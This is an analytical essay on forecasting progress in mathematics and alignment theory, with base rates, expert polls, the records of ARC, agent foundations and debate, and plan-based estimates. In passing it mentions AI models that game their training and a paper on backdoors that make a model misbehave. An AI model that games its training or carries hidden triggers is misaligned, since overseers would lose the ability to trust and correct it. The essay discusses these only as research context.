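Sempere planned to count the solved conjectures after three, five and ten years, and to become more sceptical of Laplace's rule if the number fell outside its 99% range. The three-year count could easily fit either method, but the ten-year count should be the most informative. If the conjectures are independent, a 100-year half-life would usually produce 8 to 20 solutions in ten years, which does not overlap with the range from Laplace's rule.

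The first of these checks was due around the end of 2025. The later ones will be harder to interpret because they will include the AI proofs of 2026. A single new tool or technique can make many conjectures more likely to be resolved, so 206 conjectures provide much less evidence than 206 independent trials would. Sempere also proposed a quicker test that would avoid this problem: taking Wikipedia's list from 2015 and counting how many of its problems mathematicians had solved by 2022. He did not run it because checking each problem would have taken too long.

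### Which problems reach the list

All these figures describe conjectures famous enough for Wikipedia, and a conjecture often becomes famous because people have failed to prove it. Conjectures settled within a few years tend to become ordinary theorems or be forgotten. Hisano and Sornette suspected that their list was missing many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to settle.

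A list of open problems can greatly understate how quickly mathematicians solve new conjectures, because it leaves out the ones they have already solved. Suppose mathematicians pose 100 conjectures in one year. Eighty are fairly easy, with a half-life of five years, and 20 are hard, with a half-life of 100 years. Within ten years mathematicians would solve 60 of the easy ones and about one of the hard ones, or 61% of the total. After 50 years they would have solved almost all the easy ones, and about 14 hard ones would remain, each with a 7% chance of being solved in the next ten years. If an encyclopedia listed only those 14, a reader who used it to estimate a new conjecture's chance of being solved within ten years would get 7% instead of 61%.

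This example also shows why a problem's age can be informative even if its own hazard never changes. The conjectures still open after ten years include 20 easy and 19 hard ones, and their average chance of being solved in the next ten years is 42%. For those still open after 20 years, the average is 22%, because each additional year without a solution makes it more likely that a conjecture is hard. Laplace's rule also gives a chance that falls with age, but its early numbers come from an arbitrary assumption.

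Other biases work in the opposite direction. Bergal points out that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody eventually solved it. A list missing the forgotten, unsolved ones would make the half-life look too short. Bergal also suspects that very recent solutions are easier to remember. Nobody has measured how much these biases cancel out.

The number of years a problem has been open may also be a poor measure of how much work it has received. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Yet Howlett (2026), in *Why no one is trying to solve math’s greatest mystery*, reported in May 2026 that hardly anyone was trying to prove it. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) records a formally verified proof six months later. Laplace's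 rule would have given a 0.6% chance of a solution in 2026, counting every year since 1859 as a full attempt, including years when most mathematicians were working on something else.

The missing easy conjectures are a reason to go above 7% for a new alignment problem. But a conjecture is already stated precisely, while some alignment problems, such as detecting when a network performs well "for the wrong reasons", still need a definition. A forecast for such a problem has to include the time needed to define it, which the half-life does not include.

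### What experts expected

A forecaster could also ask experts on the problem. William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has done this three times for P versus NP. *The P=?NP Poll* (Gasarch, 2002) reports the first poll, in which 79 of 100 respondents said when they expected a solution or that there would never be one. Seventeen of the 79 (22%) chose a date before 2020. Juris Hartmanis of Cornell University said 2012, and László Lovász, then at Microsoft, said 2017. Jeff Hirst, a logician, remembered telling a colleague in the mid-1980s that somebody would "for sure" solve the problem by 1990.

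For the same period, from 2002 to the end of 2019, a constant hazard with a 100-year half-life gives a 12% chance and Laplace's rule gives 36%. The constant-hazard estimate was closest to the outcome, but one problem is not enough to show which method is best.

Experts tend to predict later dates as time passes. In the first poll, in 2002, half of those who answered the question expected a solution before 2040. Gasarch's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* reports that about half of the 124 respondents to the third poll, in 2019, expected one before 2050. David Barrington of the University of Massachusetts predicted 2030 in the first poll and 2040 in the second, ten years later. Clyde Kruskal predicted 2036 in 2002 and kept that date in 2019, explaining that he wanted to be wrong only once.

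A constant hazard rate implies a predicted date that keeps moving, though such a date can look like wishful thinking. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, told Gasarch in 2019 that he would always say 50 years in the future. An average wait of 50 years corresponds to a hazard of about 2% a year, and if nothing new happens, the average wait from any later date is still 50 years. Someone who answers this way should give the hazard rate instead, because other people can compare it with the record.

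The share of respondents who expected a solution before 2100 fell from 62% in 2002 to 53% in 2012, then rose to 66% in 2019. The rise amazed Gasarch, who had seen little or no progress since 2012. If there was no progress, the rise must have come from changes in who answered, how the poll worked or the general mood. Gasarch had moved the poll from email to an online form, and only some of the respondents had taken part before.

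Some experts reasoned from the age of the P versus NP problem. Gasarch's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 74* reports the second poll, in which Paul Beame of the University of Washington noted that the problem was 40 years old and offered an even bet on a solution in the next 40. Laplace's rule gives a probability within a percentage point of his. Beame also recalled a 1986 magazine article in which two prominent researchers expected a solution by 2000.

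Scott Aaronson, also a complexity theorist, objected to forecasting when a proof would arrive. He said he could not tell whether it would take decades, centuries or millennia, because it would depend almost entirely on knowledge that does not exist yet. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a year. It weakens a base rate less, because a base rate is calculated only from how often solutions have arrived in the past and requires no idea of what the next one will contain. But the objection does imply that the forecaster should consider a wide range of hazard rates. If the half-life is equally likely to be 30, 100 or 1,000 years, for example, the ten-year chance is the average of 21%, 7% and 1%, or about 9%.

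Experts can also misjudge which problem will be solved first. According to a popular story, often told without a source, the mathematician David Hilbert ranked three problems in a 1919 lecture. He hoped to live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and thought the youngest people in the room might see one of Fermat's Last Theorem. He thought nobody there would live to see a proof that 2 raised to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it is not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Rodion Kuzmin proved this in 1930, Andrew Wiles published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, and the Riemann hypothesis is still unproven. If the story is accurate, Hilbert had the order exactly backwards. People probably retell it for that reason, so it is weak evidence of how often leading mathematicians make such mistakes.

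Experts are also sometimes wrong about which way a problem will turn out. In 2012, Lane Hemaspaandra, who edits the column that published Gasarch's polls, listed four beliefs that most theorists had held earlier in his career, three of which had turned out to be false. For example, most theorists doubted that interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover, could cover every problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory. Adi Shamir proved that they can. Hisano and Sornette counted a conjecture as solved whether someone had proved or refuted it, so a forecaster who wants the chance of a proof has to multiply the base rate by the chance that the conjecture is true. A 7% chance of a resolution and a 60% chance that the conjecture is true give about a 4% chance of a proof.

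### One target or many

A 7% chance in ten years sounds discouraging to a funder who needs one particular theorem. A programme with many open problems is in a better position if a solution to any of them would be useful. Suppose it has 20 independent problems, each with a half-life of 100 years and therefore a 7% chance of being solved within ten years. The chance that none is solved in that time is (2^(−1/10))²⁰ = 2⁻², or 25%, so the chance of at least one solution is 75%.

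Independence is a strong assumption here, because the problems in a research programme share methods and people by definition. If the 20 problems fall into four groups of five, and a single idea would solve a whole group, there are only four independent chances. With the same half-life for each group, the probability of at least one solution falls to 24%. If one idea would solve all 20, it is 7% again. In both cases the average number of problems solved is still 1.3, because solutions are less likely but arrive several at a time.

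Forecasters can also become too optimistic after a success. With a yearly hazard of 0.7%, Sempere's 206 conjectures should produce one or two solutions every year. News that mathematicians have solved a famous old problem is therefore normal, and isn't evidence that any other particular problem will be solved soon. To judge a success, a forecaster also needs to know how many other problems were on the list at the time. A programme that announces one solution after ten years has done about as well as the base rate predicts if it had 15 independent problems, and much better if it had named only that one in advance.

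## Taking a base rate from the record of alignment theory

Base rates from mathematics suit a forecast about one named problem. To forecast whether a research programme will produce any results in the next two years, a funder can instead use the programme's own record. This requires a dated list of its results, the time between them, and a formula that turns the record into a probability.

The three lists below include definitions, theorems, methods and clearly posed problems that researchers treat as results in their own right. Each date refers to an early public version, usually a preprint or forum post.

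### Agent foundations

| Year | Result | Years since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Tiling agents: explains why an agent struggles to trust a successor that reasons the way it does | – |
| 2014 | Robust cooperation: proves that programs which read each other's code can cooperate without being copies | 1 |
| 2015 | Reflective oracles: let an agent reason without paradox about agents as powerful as itself | 1 |
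| 2016 | Logical induction: assigns probabilities to unproved statements so well that no efficient trader with limited risk could profit from them without limit | 1 |
| 2017 | Functional decision theory: tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of every copy of its decision procedure | 1 |
| 2020 | Infra-Bayesianism: lets a learner cope when the truth is not among its hypotheses | 3 |
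| 2020 | Cartesian frames: describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings | 0 |
| 2021 | Finite factored sets: infer which variables come before which from patterns in data | 1 |
| 2025 | Limit-computable grains of truth: give players in a game consistent beliefs about one another's strategies | 4 |

The median gap is one year and the longest is four. Each gap could be wrong by almost a year because the table uses calendar years. Some dates are also a matter of convention. For example, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) still cites the tiling agents paper as an "early draft" from 2013.

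The gap from 2017 to 2020 overlaps with MIRI's policy of keeping most results private, so it is weak evidence of how fast the researchers were working. The four-year gap depends on a judgement about the last entry, which concerns the grain of truth problem. A player that learns by updating probabilities can learn to predict its opponents only if it initially gave their actual strategies some probability. The grain of truth problem is to find a set of strategies rich enough for all the players to do this for each other. Bourgon credits Jan Leike with using reflective oracles to solve it, and a 2025 paper by Cole Wyeth and colleagues, which Arb Research lists under agent foundations, extends the solution to a much wider range of games.

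*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) belongs to the same line of work. It proves that there is an oracle that would let agents predict a universe containing agents like themselves. If both papers count as extensions of the 2015 result, the programme has produced nothing new since 2021, and the longest gap is five years and has not yet ended.

### The Alignment Research Center

LessWrong's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, a page that collects forum posts about the organisation, gives exact dates for all but the last of these.

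| Date | Result | Months since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 14 December 2021 | Eliciting latent knowledge: asks how to make a model report what it knows, as in the case of the tampered security camera | – |
| 20 November 2022 | The presumption of independence: asks for a general way to make estimates from arguments that fall short of proof | 11 |
| 13 September 2024 | Estimating tail risk: proposes ways to work out how often a network will do something very rare and harmful | 22 |
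| 18 October 2024 | Low probability estimation: tests methods of this kind on language models | 1 |
| 18 November 2025 | The matching sampling principle: conjectures that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as sampling | 13 |
| May 2026 | Wide random networks: proves that a mechanistic estimator can beat sampling on networks with random weights | 6 |

The median gap between results is 11 months and the longest is 22. During the longest gap, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes in May 2023 for solving matrix completion problems, and it advertised for theorists the next month. After May 2026, ARC announced a contest on its blog to improve its algorithms for random networks, and Winer's overview of the research followed. Neither is a new result, so the current gap had reached about seven months by December 2026.

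Two of these entries show how much a list depends on the criteria for inclusion. The matching sampling principle is more precise than most research goals. Neyman and colleagues consider the error a sampler would make after running a network on a given number of random inputs. They conjecture that, for any type of network, a mechanistic estimator can match that error in the same amount of time if it is given an explanation of the network's structure about as long as the list of its weights. Their first version had a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. The final version closes it by testing the estimator on randomly chosen cases that the explanation could not have listed in advance. But nobody can yet prove or refute the principle, because ARC has not formally defined "mechanistic".

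The 2026 entry is a theorem from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that their method reaches a given small error about n times faster than sampling, where n is the number of neurons in each layer. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, the rules by which neurons transform their inputs. In experiments on a more common kind of network, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

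### Debate

| Year | Result | Years since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | The debate proposal: trains two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge | – |
| 2020 | Obfuscated arguments: debaters can win with a long argument whose error neither side can locate | 2 |
| 2023 | Doubly-efficient debate: rules that let an honest debater win with modest computation against a far more powerful opponent | 3 |
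| 2025 | Prover-estimator debate: one system breaks a claim into parts and the other rates how likely each part is, so that honesty can win without anyone finding the error | 2 |

The median gap is two years, the longest is three, and the average is 2.3. With so few entries, the average depends heavily on what the list includes. MIRI's update for 2020 mentions two alternative debate proposals by Evan Hubinger, then one of its researchers. Adding them would lower the average to 1.4 years but wouldn't change the median or the longest gap.

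### How the gaps change with the bar

Many of these entries pose a problem or offer a framework. A stricter count would include only proofs that at least partly answer a question somebody had already asked. In agent foundations, those are robust cooperation, reflective oracles, logical induction and the 2025 work on grains of truth. Only the May 2026 theorem would qualify from ARC, and only the 2023 and 2025 protocols from debate. Other forecasters could reasonably add infra-Bayesianism, since it addresses a weakness that was already well known.

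A forecaster using a very loose bar could count everything in Arb Research's review. For 2025, the review's web page *Theory* lists ten papers under agent foundations, four under tiling agents, five under heuristic explanations (ARC's field), and four under asymptotic guarantees, which includes debate theory.

| Programme | Main list: median and longest gap | Stricter bar: median and longest gap | Loose bar: average gap in 2025 |
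|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 1 year, 4 years | 1 year, 9 years | 26 days |
| ARC | 11 months, 22 months | One result, so no gaps | 10 weeks |
| Debate | 2 years, 3 years | A single gap of 2 years | 3 months |

The loose count is nearly useless to a funder because it counts criticism of a research programme as output. For example, *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, by former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, is one of the five outputs on heuristic explanations. Under the stricter bar, the median gap between results in agent foundations stays at one year, because three of the four results came in consecutive years, but the longest gap grows from four years to nine. A forecaster who knew only the median would badly underestimate how long the programme can go without a result.

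Some of ARC's work is also borderline. In mid-May 2026, Hilton, Robinson and colleagues posted *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, which covers several problems, such as estimating how many solutions a random logic puzzle has. Their methods roughly match or beat sampling on most of these problems but do worse on one, the permanent of a random matrix (a sum of products similar to the determinant). The post would qualify if the bar were matching sampling on a new problem, but not if it were beating sampling on every problem studied. Counting both this post and ARC's 2024 paper on backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) would lower the median gap on ARC's main list from 11 months to six.

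### Who chose the results

The programmes chose most of these entries themselves. Reflective oracles, logical induction, functional decision theory, Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism feature prominently in MIRI's annual reviews, and ARC announced every entry on its list. The selection also reflects hindsight, since a result is more likely to appear if people still discuss it. For example, *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), which derives limits on how far an agent can verify changes to itself, cites the tiling agents paper from 13 years earlier.

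A list made in hindsight leaves out results that looked important at the time. MIRI (2017) described model polymorphism, which Benya Fallenstein proposed in late 2012, as perhaps the last big step in the study of how agents can trust their successors. Bourgon thought MIRI's most important advance of 2015 was probably splitting the problem of logical uncertainty into two parts. Logical induction solved both parts at once the following year, and the split became part of that result's history. In 2020 Abram Demski called a revised argument against causal decision theory, a standard account of rational choice, "a large-ish decision theory result". The list includes none of the three, so the gaps between its entries look longer than they seemed to the researchers.

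ARC's list is too recent to have gone through this filter. In ten years people may remember the matching sampling principle and forget both posts from 2024. The gaps between its entries therefore look shorter than those in agent foundations, even if the two programmes are equally productive.

A larger bias comes from the choice of programmes. All three are well known because they produced something, while a programme that published nothing for five years and closed would not have a list. Arb Research admits to a related problem in its own review, which tries to include early-stage work but mostly covers topics people can already write papers on. These rates may therefore be too high for a new programme.

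### From a record to a probability

Suppose results arrive independently at a constant average rate of λ per year. The chance of no result in the next h years is then e^(−λh). The forecaster does not know λ, but can average this chance over all possible rates, giving more weight to rates that fit the record better.

The weights need a starting point. A common choice is the Jeffreys prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, which initially gives each rate a weight proportional to λ^(−1/2). Seeing n results in T years multiplies that weight by λⁿe^(−λT), because rates that would often produce such a record become more plausible. The new weight is λ^(n−1/2)e^(−λT), and adding it up over all rates gives a total proportional to 1/T^(n+1/2). If the next h years are also empty, T becomes T + h and nothing else changes. The chance of no result is the ratio of the two totals, (T/(T + h))^(n+1/2),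 so the chance of at least one result is

1 − (T/(T + h))^(n+1/2)

A hypothetical programme has produced four qualifying results in eight years. For the next two years, T/(T + h) is 8/10, so the chance of no qualifying result is 0.8 raised to the power 4.5, or 37%. The chance of at least one is therefore 63%.

A simpler method, which treats the observed rate as the true rate, gives almost the same answer. Four results in eight years is 0.5 a year, so the chance of at least one result in the next two years is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. The two methods differ more when there are few past results. If the programme had produced nothing in eight years, the simpler method would put its chance of ever producing a result at 0%, while the formula would give 11% for the next two years.

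The rate behind the 63% is very uncertain. After four results in eight years, there is a 90% chance that the true rate lies between about 0.2 and 1.1 a year. The lower rate would give a 34% chance of a result within two years, and the higher one 88%. The choice of prior matters much less. A prior that gave every rate equal weight would make the exponent n + 1 and the answer 67%.

Unlike Laplace's rule, the formula gives the same answer whether the forecaster measures time in years or in days. But it also fails for very young programmes. A programme that started a month ago and has no results would get an 80% chance of producing something within two years, almost all of it from the prior. Until a programme has a few years of its own record, the record of similar programmes, including any that failed, is a better starting point.

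### Applying the formula to the three programmes

Each of the three lists begins with a result, because nobody would have started the list without one. Counting that result would exaggerate the rate, so the next table leaves it out of the count but measures time from its date to the end of 2026.

| Programme | Years observed | Later results, main list | Two-year chance | Results under the stricter bar | Two-year chance |
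|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 13 | 8 | 70% | 4 | 47% |
| ARC | 5 | 5 | 84% | 1 | 40% |
| Debate | 8 | 3 | 54% | 2 | 43% |

On the main lists, ARC looks much more productive than debate theory. Under the stricter bar, the estimates are too close to rank the programmes. ARC's 40% estimate is based on a single theorem, and plausible rates give anything from 7% to 79%. Two people could agree on every date and still differ by 44 percentage points on ARC because they have different results in mind.

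The estimate also depends on which years are counted. Agent foundations produced a result every year from 2013 to 2017, but only four in the following nine years. Counting only those nine years lowers the chance of a result within two years from 70% to 59%. This is the better figure for a forecast made now, because the earlier results came from an institute that then had a different team and published by default.

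### Why results cluster

The formula assumes that each result arrives independently, but theorists often describe how a new tool can solve several problems that had been stuck for the same reason. MIRI's researchers developed reflective oracles and used them in 2015 to build versions of two standard models of ideal learning that could reason about agents like themselves. Leike applied the oracles to the grain of truth problem, and others used them to work out which kinds of self-reference are possible. Logical induction similarly helped with several problems in 2016, and it revived work on self-trust.

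ARC's work on random products shows how one method can be reused across problems. The goal in each problem is to find the average of a product of many random factors. Multiplying out the whole product would take far too long, so the method multiplies in one factor at a time. After each step, it simplifies the expression by keeping the parts most likely to affect the final average. Once the researchers knew how to choose those parts for one problem, they could adapt the procedure to others. Winer describes a similar cycle across the whole agenda, in which the matching sampling principle led to many concrete problems and progress on them clarified the larger goal.

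Results also cluster because one researcher can produce several of them. Scott Garrabrant joined MIRI in 2015 and went on to lead the work on logical induction, Cartesian frames and finite factored sets. If he had taken another job, the agent foundations list might be missing three of its nine entries. One person can also contribute to several programmes. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, names Paul Christiano among the six people who proved the robust cooperation theorem. Christiano also helped write the papers on reflective oracles and the original debate proposal, and is a senior author of ARC's 2026 theorem. The three records are therefore not independent samples of how quickly alignment theory advances.

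Some clusters of papers appear only because researchers wrote up several results at once, even if they found them months apart. For example, MIRI spent part of 2016 working through a backlog of older results, and its leaders later thought they had given too much time to write-ups that year.

The dates alone are weak evidence about whether results cluster. If results arrive independently at a constant rate, the standard deviation of the gaps between them should roughly equal the average gap. ARC's five gaps average 10.6 months with a standard deviation of 7.9, so they are slightly more regular than expected. But five gaps are too few to rule out clustering, and a list of main results tends to hide it by including only the most memorable result from each burst. Researchers' accounts of how one result led to another are better evidence.

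### What clustering does to the forecast

Clustering makes empty periods more likely than the formula implies. Suppose the invented programme's four results came from two breakthroughs that led to two papers each. Then only two independent events have occurred in eight years, and the formula gives a 43% chance of another within two years instead of 63%. If all four papers came from one breakthrough, the chance is 28%. The long-run number of papers may be the same in each case, because rarer breakthroughs would each bring more papers.

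A funder who needs at least one result before a deadline should therefore count breakthroughs. One who cares about total output over a decade can count papers, but should expect the total to vary more than a constant rate implies.

Because results cluster, the date of the latest one also helps predict the next, which it would not do if the rate were constant. Suppose that the invented programme alternates between active phases, in which it averages one result a year, and quiet phases of the same length, in which it produces nothing. Its long-run rate is still half a result a year, so the constant-rate formula still gives a 63% chance of a result in the next two years. But the actual chance is 86% if the programme stays active for those two years and zero if it stays quiet. A recent result suggests that the programme is active, especially if the researchers can name other problems that the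 same method should solve.

By this reasoning, ARC's chance of another result on its main list may be even higher than 84%. Neyman and colleagues reported that ARC made its fastest conceptual and theoretical progress since at least 2022 in 2025, and two further pieces of work followed in May 2026. But ARC's staff is also changing. Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that he plans to spend the next six months mainly driving the research forward and wants to automate as much of it as possible. The past five years include periods with and without Christiano, but in neither did ARC have the larger team it now plans to build. A forecaster can start from 84% but has to look at the planned work to decide how far to move from it.

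## Estimating from the programme's own plan

A programme's record comes from problems it has already solved, and the next one may be harder. A plan-based estimate starts from the remaining work. The forecaster lists the steps between the programme and its next qualifying result, estimates each one's chance of success, and combines them into one probability. Forecasters often call this the inside view, and call an estimate from comparable past cases the outside view.

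### Drawing the plan as a graph

Research plans usually include some steps that must all succeed and others that are alternatives, where one success is enough. A forecaster can draw the plan as a graph, with an arrow from each subproblem to the problem it would help solve, and mark which subproblems are required together and which are alternatives.

The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* includes such a graph from 2024. The graph has alignment itself, which ARC calls intent alignment, at the top and two central subproblems below it. One is alignment robustness, which means staying aligned on inputs unlike those in training. The other is eliciting latent knowledge, the problem behind the security-camera example. ARC hoped to make progress on both using heuristic explanations, which are mathematical accounts of why a network behaves as it does. An algorithm could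 find and use these explanations, and they need not meet the standard of proof.

According to a footnote, an arrow means only that solving one problem should help solve another. In some cases all the subproblems are necessary and in others any one is enough. ARC did not mark which, so the last column below is an interpretation of its descriptions.

| Problem | Subproblems | How many are needed |
|---|---|---|
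| Intent alignment | Alignment robustness; eliciting latent knowledge | Unclear |
| Alignment robustness | Low probability estimation (how likely is a rare, harmful output?); mechanism distinction (did the model produce its answer in an abnormal way?) | Either |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Mechanism distinction | The only route on the graph |
| Low probability estimation | Heuristic explanations | Required |
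| Mechanism distinction | Heuristic explanations | Required |
| Heuristic explanations | A formal definition; an efficient way to find them | Both |

### Combining the steps

If a plan needs several independent steps to all succeed, its chance of success is the product of their chances. If any one step would be enough, the forecaster multiplies the steps' chances of failure and subtracts the result from one. Two independent steps with a 50% chance each give the plan a 25% chance if both are needed and a 75% chance if either is enough.

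The two rules produce very different probabilities for ARC's next result and for the success of its whole plan. If ARC worked on mechanistic estimators for four types of network, with a 40% chance of success on each, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. If its plan had four requirements, each with a 40% chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all would be 0.4⁴, or less than 3%.

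Alternatives are less useful when they share a step. The graph has two routes to alignment robustness, but both depend on heuristic explanations. Suppose ARC has a 20% chance of finding adequate explanations, and each route would then have an 80% chance of working. One route alone has a 16% chance of success. Having both raises the chance only to 19% (0.2 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2)), because a failure to find explanations would block both. A forecaster who treated the two routes as independent 16% chances would estimate 29%.

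Steps can also be correlated because they rely on the same unproved idea. Suppose the idea is equally likely to be right or wrong, and each of two steps has an 80% chance of success if it is right and 20% if it is wrong. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the two are more likely to succeed together or fail together than if they were independent.

| Relation between the steps | Both succeed | At least one succeeds |
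|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25% | 75% |
| Both rely on the uncertain idea | 34% | 66% |
| Always succeed or fail together | 50% | 50% |

Correlation therefore makes a plan more likely to succeed if every part has to work, but less likely if only one does. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the many attempts to shape how models generalise from their training as promising but highly correlated bets. Very capable models may learn to game their training however developers set it up, and then all these attempts would fail.

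The effect can be very large when the probabilities are small. Neyman and colleagues imagine a detector that flags an AI system's output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a flag is one in 10¹⁸. If they always occurred together, it would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. In the example, the researchers know that the conditions are independent because they understand the network's structure.

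Forecasters rarely know this much about research steps, so it is safer to estimate the chance of each step assuming all the earlier ones have succeeded. Multiplying these conditional chances gives the right answer whether or not the steps are correlated. In the middle row of the table, for example, the first step has a 50% chance, and its success raises the chance of the second to 68%, so the chance that both succeed is 34%. Forecasters should also avoid splitting a plan too finely. Ten steps at 90% each have only a 35% chance of all succeeding, so a small, careless allowance for failure at every step can make a good plan look unlikely to succeed.

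If a researcher has given an overall estimate, the forecaster can compare it with the estimates for individual steps. Christiano writes that ARC's plan depends mainly on two bets. One is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which Christiano considers "very likely". The other is that finding such explanations for neural networks is tractable, which Christiano rates at "less than 50-50". If these phrases mean 90% and 45%, the chance of winning both bets is about 40%. Christiano's overall figure of about 10% then implies that the remaining conditions, such as finishing before AI makes ARC's researchers obsolete, have about a 25% chance of being met if both bets succeed.

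### Which step to try first

Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, describes the common mistake of doing the easy parts of a project first, then meeting an obstacle in the hard part that ruins the whole plan. Steinhardt recommends starting with the steps that provide the most information per unit of time. These are not always the hardest steps, because a step may be hard only in that it takes a long time. A long but familiar calculation will probably work, while a short, unfamiliar step could quickly show that the project is impossible.

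To apply this rule, the forecaster can assume that failure comes to light at a constant rate while researchers work on a step. If the step takes t months and succeeds with probability p, then p = e^(−λt), where λ is the monthly failure rate. Solving for λ gives

λ = ln(1/p) / t

The researchers should do the step with the highest λ first. Theorists can often choose the order of their steps, because they can derive a theorem from an unproved lemma and return to the lemma later.

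Suppose the invented programme with four results in eight years now plans to prove a theorem in three steps, all of them necessary.

| Step | Chance of success | Duration | Monthly failure rate λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule out a suspected counterexample | 60% | 4 months | 0.128 |
| Prove a lemma | 80% | 2 months | 0.112 |
| Derive the theorem from the lemma | 70% | 8 months | 0.045 |

The chance that all three steps succeed is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 34%. The table lists the steps in the order that would reveal a failure soonest. If the plan fails, researchers following this order will find out after 4.1 months on average, compared with 4.3 months if they did the shortest step first, 4.8 if they started with the step least likely to succeed, and 6.4 if they started with the most likely.

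Steinhardt also considers projects in which researchers learn that a step has failed only when they reach the end of it. Which step should come first then depends on each step's chance of failure divided by its duration. That ratio is 10% a month for both the counterexample and the lemma, so either could come first.

Researchers can often learn about a step without completing it. Steinhardt suggests looking for counterexamples, solving a simplified version of the problem, or running a simulation to see whether a conjecture is true before trying to prove it. Steinhardt made little research progress for over a year before adopting this approach, and afterwards finished a project every four months on average. Other changes contributed, and one person's experience is weak evidence of how much the method would help others.

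The order of the steps affects how much early progress should raise the forecast, but not the initial 34%. The chance of completing the plan rises to 56% if the researchers rule out the counterexample first, but only to 42% if they prove the lemma first. Forecasters who hear that a programme has completed one of three steps therefore need to know which one.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) success with random networks completed part of a stage that Hilton expects to be much easier than the next, so it should raise the forecast for the whole programme only slightly. ARC may have had to start there, since a method for trained networks would probably build on one for random networks. But researchers can learn about the harder stage with less work by studying toy examples on simple models of computation. Michael Winer of ARC hopes to find structure in such examples, and writes that continued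 failure would be "a huge red flag".

### Why the steps take longer than planned

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their final-year theses when they would submit them. The students gave their best guess, and then predicted when they would finish if everything went as well as it possibly could and if everything went as badly as it possibly could.

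| Prediction | Average time predicted | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as badly as possible | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, 64% longer than their best guesses. This average leaves out four who had not finished when the researchers stopped keeping records, two semesters after the survey, so the true overrun was larger. *Backward planning*, a later study of how people predict completion times, cites research that found people also underestimate how long a wide range of other personal, academic and work tasks will take.

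The best guesses still had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual times, so students who expected to take longer generally did. A research plan may similarly show which steps will take longest even if all its durations are too short. If every step took longer by the same factor, the order that Steinhardt's rule recommends would not change, but the programme could miss a deadline. With the students' average overrun, the invented programme's 14 months of work would take 23 months, leaving one month to spare in a two-year forecast.

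People make this error partly because they think about the plan and little else. In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues recorded students thinking aloud as they predicted when they would finish an assignment. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about how the work would proceed, 7% about past experience and 3% about possible problems.

The standard remedy is reference-class forecasting, which bases a prediction on how long similar projects took. The essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends ignoring everything special about the current project, as long as the past ones were broadly similar. For research, a forecaster could find the typical ratio of actual to planned duration in a team's earlier projects and multiply the new plan's duration by it.

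Evidence from Buehler and colleagues supports using past cases, but not relying on them alone. They gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour, with a deadline one or two weeks away. Before making a prediction, some students recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished. Others recalled this and also described how it could happen again.

| Group | Average time predicted | Average time taken | Average size of the error |
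|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 1.8 days |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 days | 6.3 days | 2.0 days |
| Also linked them to the new assignment | 7.0 days | 7.0 days | 1.9 days |

After the students linked past assignments to the new one, they were about as likely to guess too long as too short, but their typical error stayed the same size. Predicting that they would finish about a day before the deadline, as they usually did, would have been worse, because this time they finished several days early. In a further experiment, people overestimated how long someone else would take, so a cautious outsider's forecast also needs checking.

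### Steps that nobody has listed

A student who is nearly finished knows what is left to write and can almost always submit something, but a theorist may be trying to prove a false statement. Extra time won't solve that problem, so a forecaster needs to estimate each step's chance of failure as well as how long it will take.

Theorists may also be unable to list all the steps in advance. Winer writes that the 2024 graph leaves out much of what ARC now considers central. A newer plan, from June 2026, has four necessary ingredients and one optional ingredient.

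| Ingredient | State in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimators for many kinds of computation | ARC has several and is still learning from each new one |
| Tools that find structure during training and pass it to the estimator | ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example |
| A way to handle real-world data | ARC has identified specific technical questions but has spent little time on them |
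| A mathematical statement of what to align the AI system to | The most neglected part, with tests still years away |
| Optional: mechanistic anomaly detection, which checks whether a model's output looks good for the right reasons | On the back burner, and Winer knows of nobody at ARC who can explain how it would work |

In 2024, anomaly detection was ARC's most promising approach to mechanism distinction, but it is now optional. The earlier plan also included "capacity allocation", which means deciding which parts of a model's behaviour most need a good explanation, and ARC now thinks it can do without this step. The matching sampling principle, which guides much of the current work, did not exist when ARC drew the graph. A forecaster who multiplied the chances of each step in the 2024 plan would have included steps that ARC later dropped and missed others that it later added.

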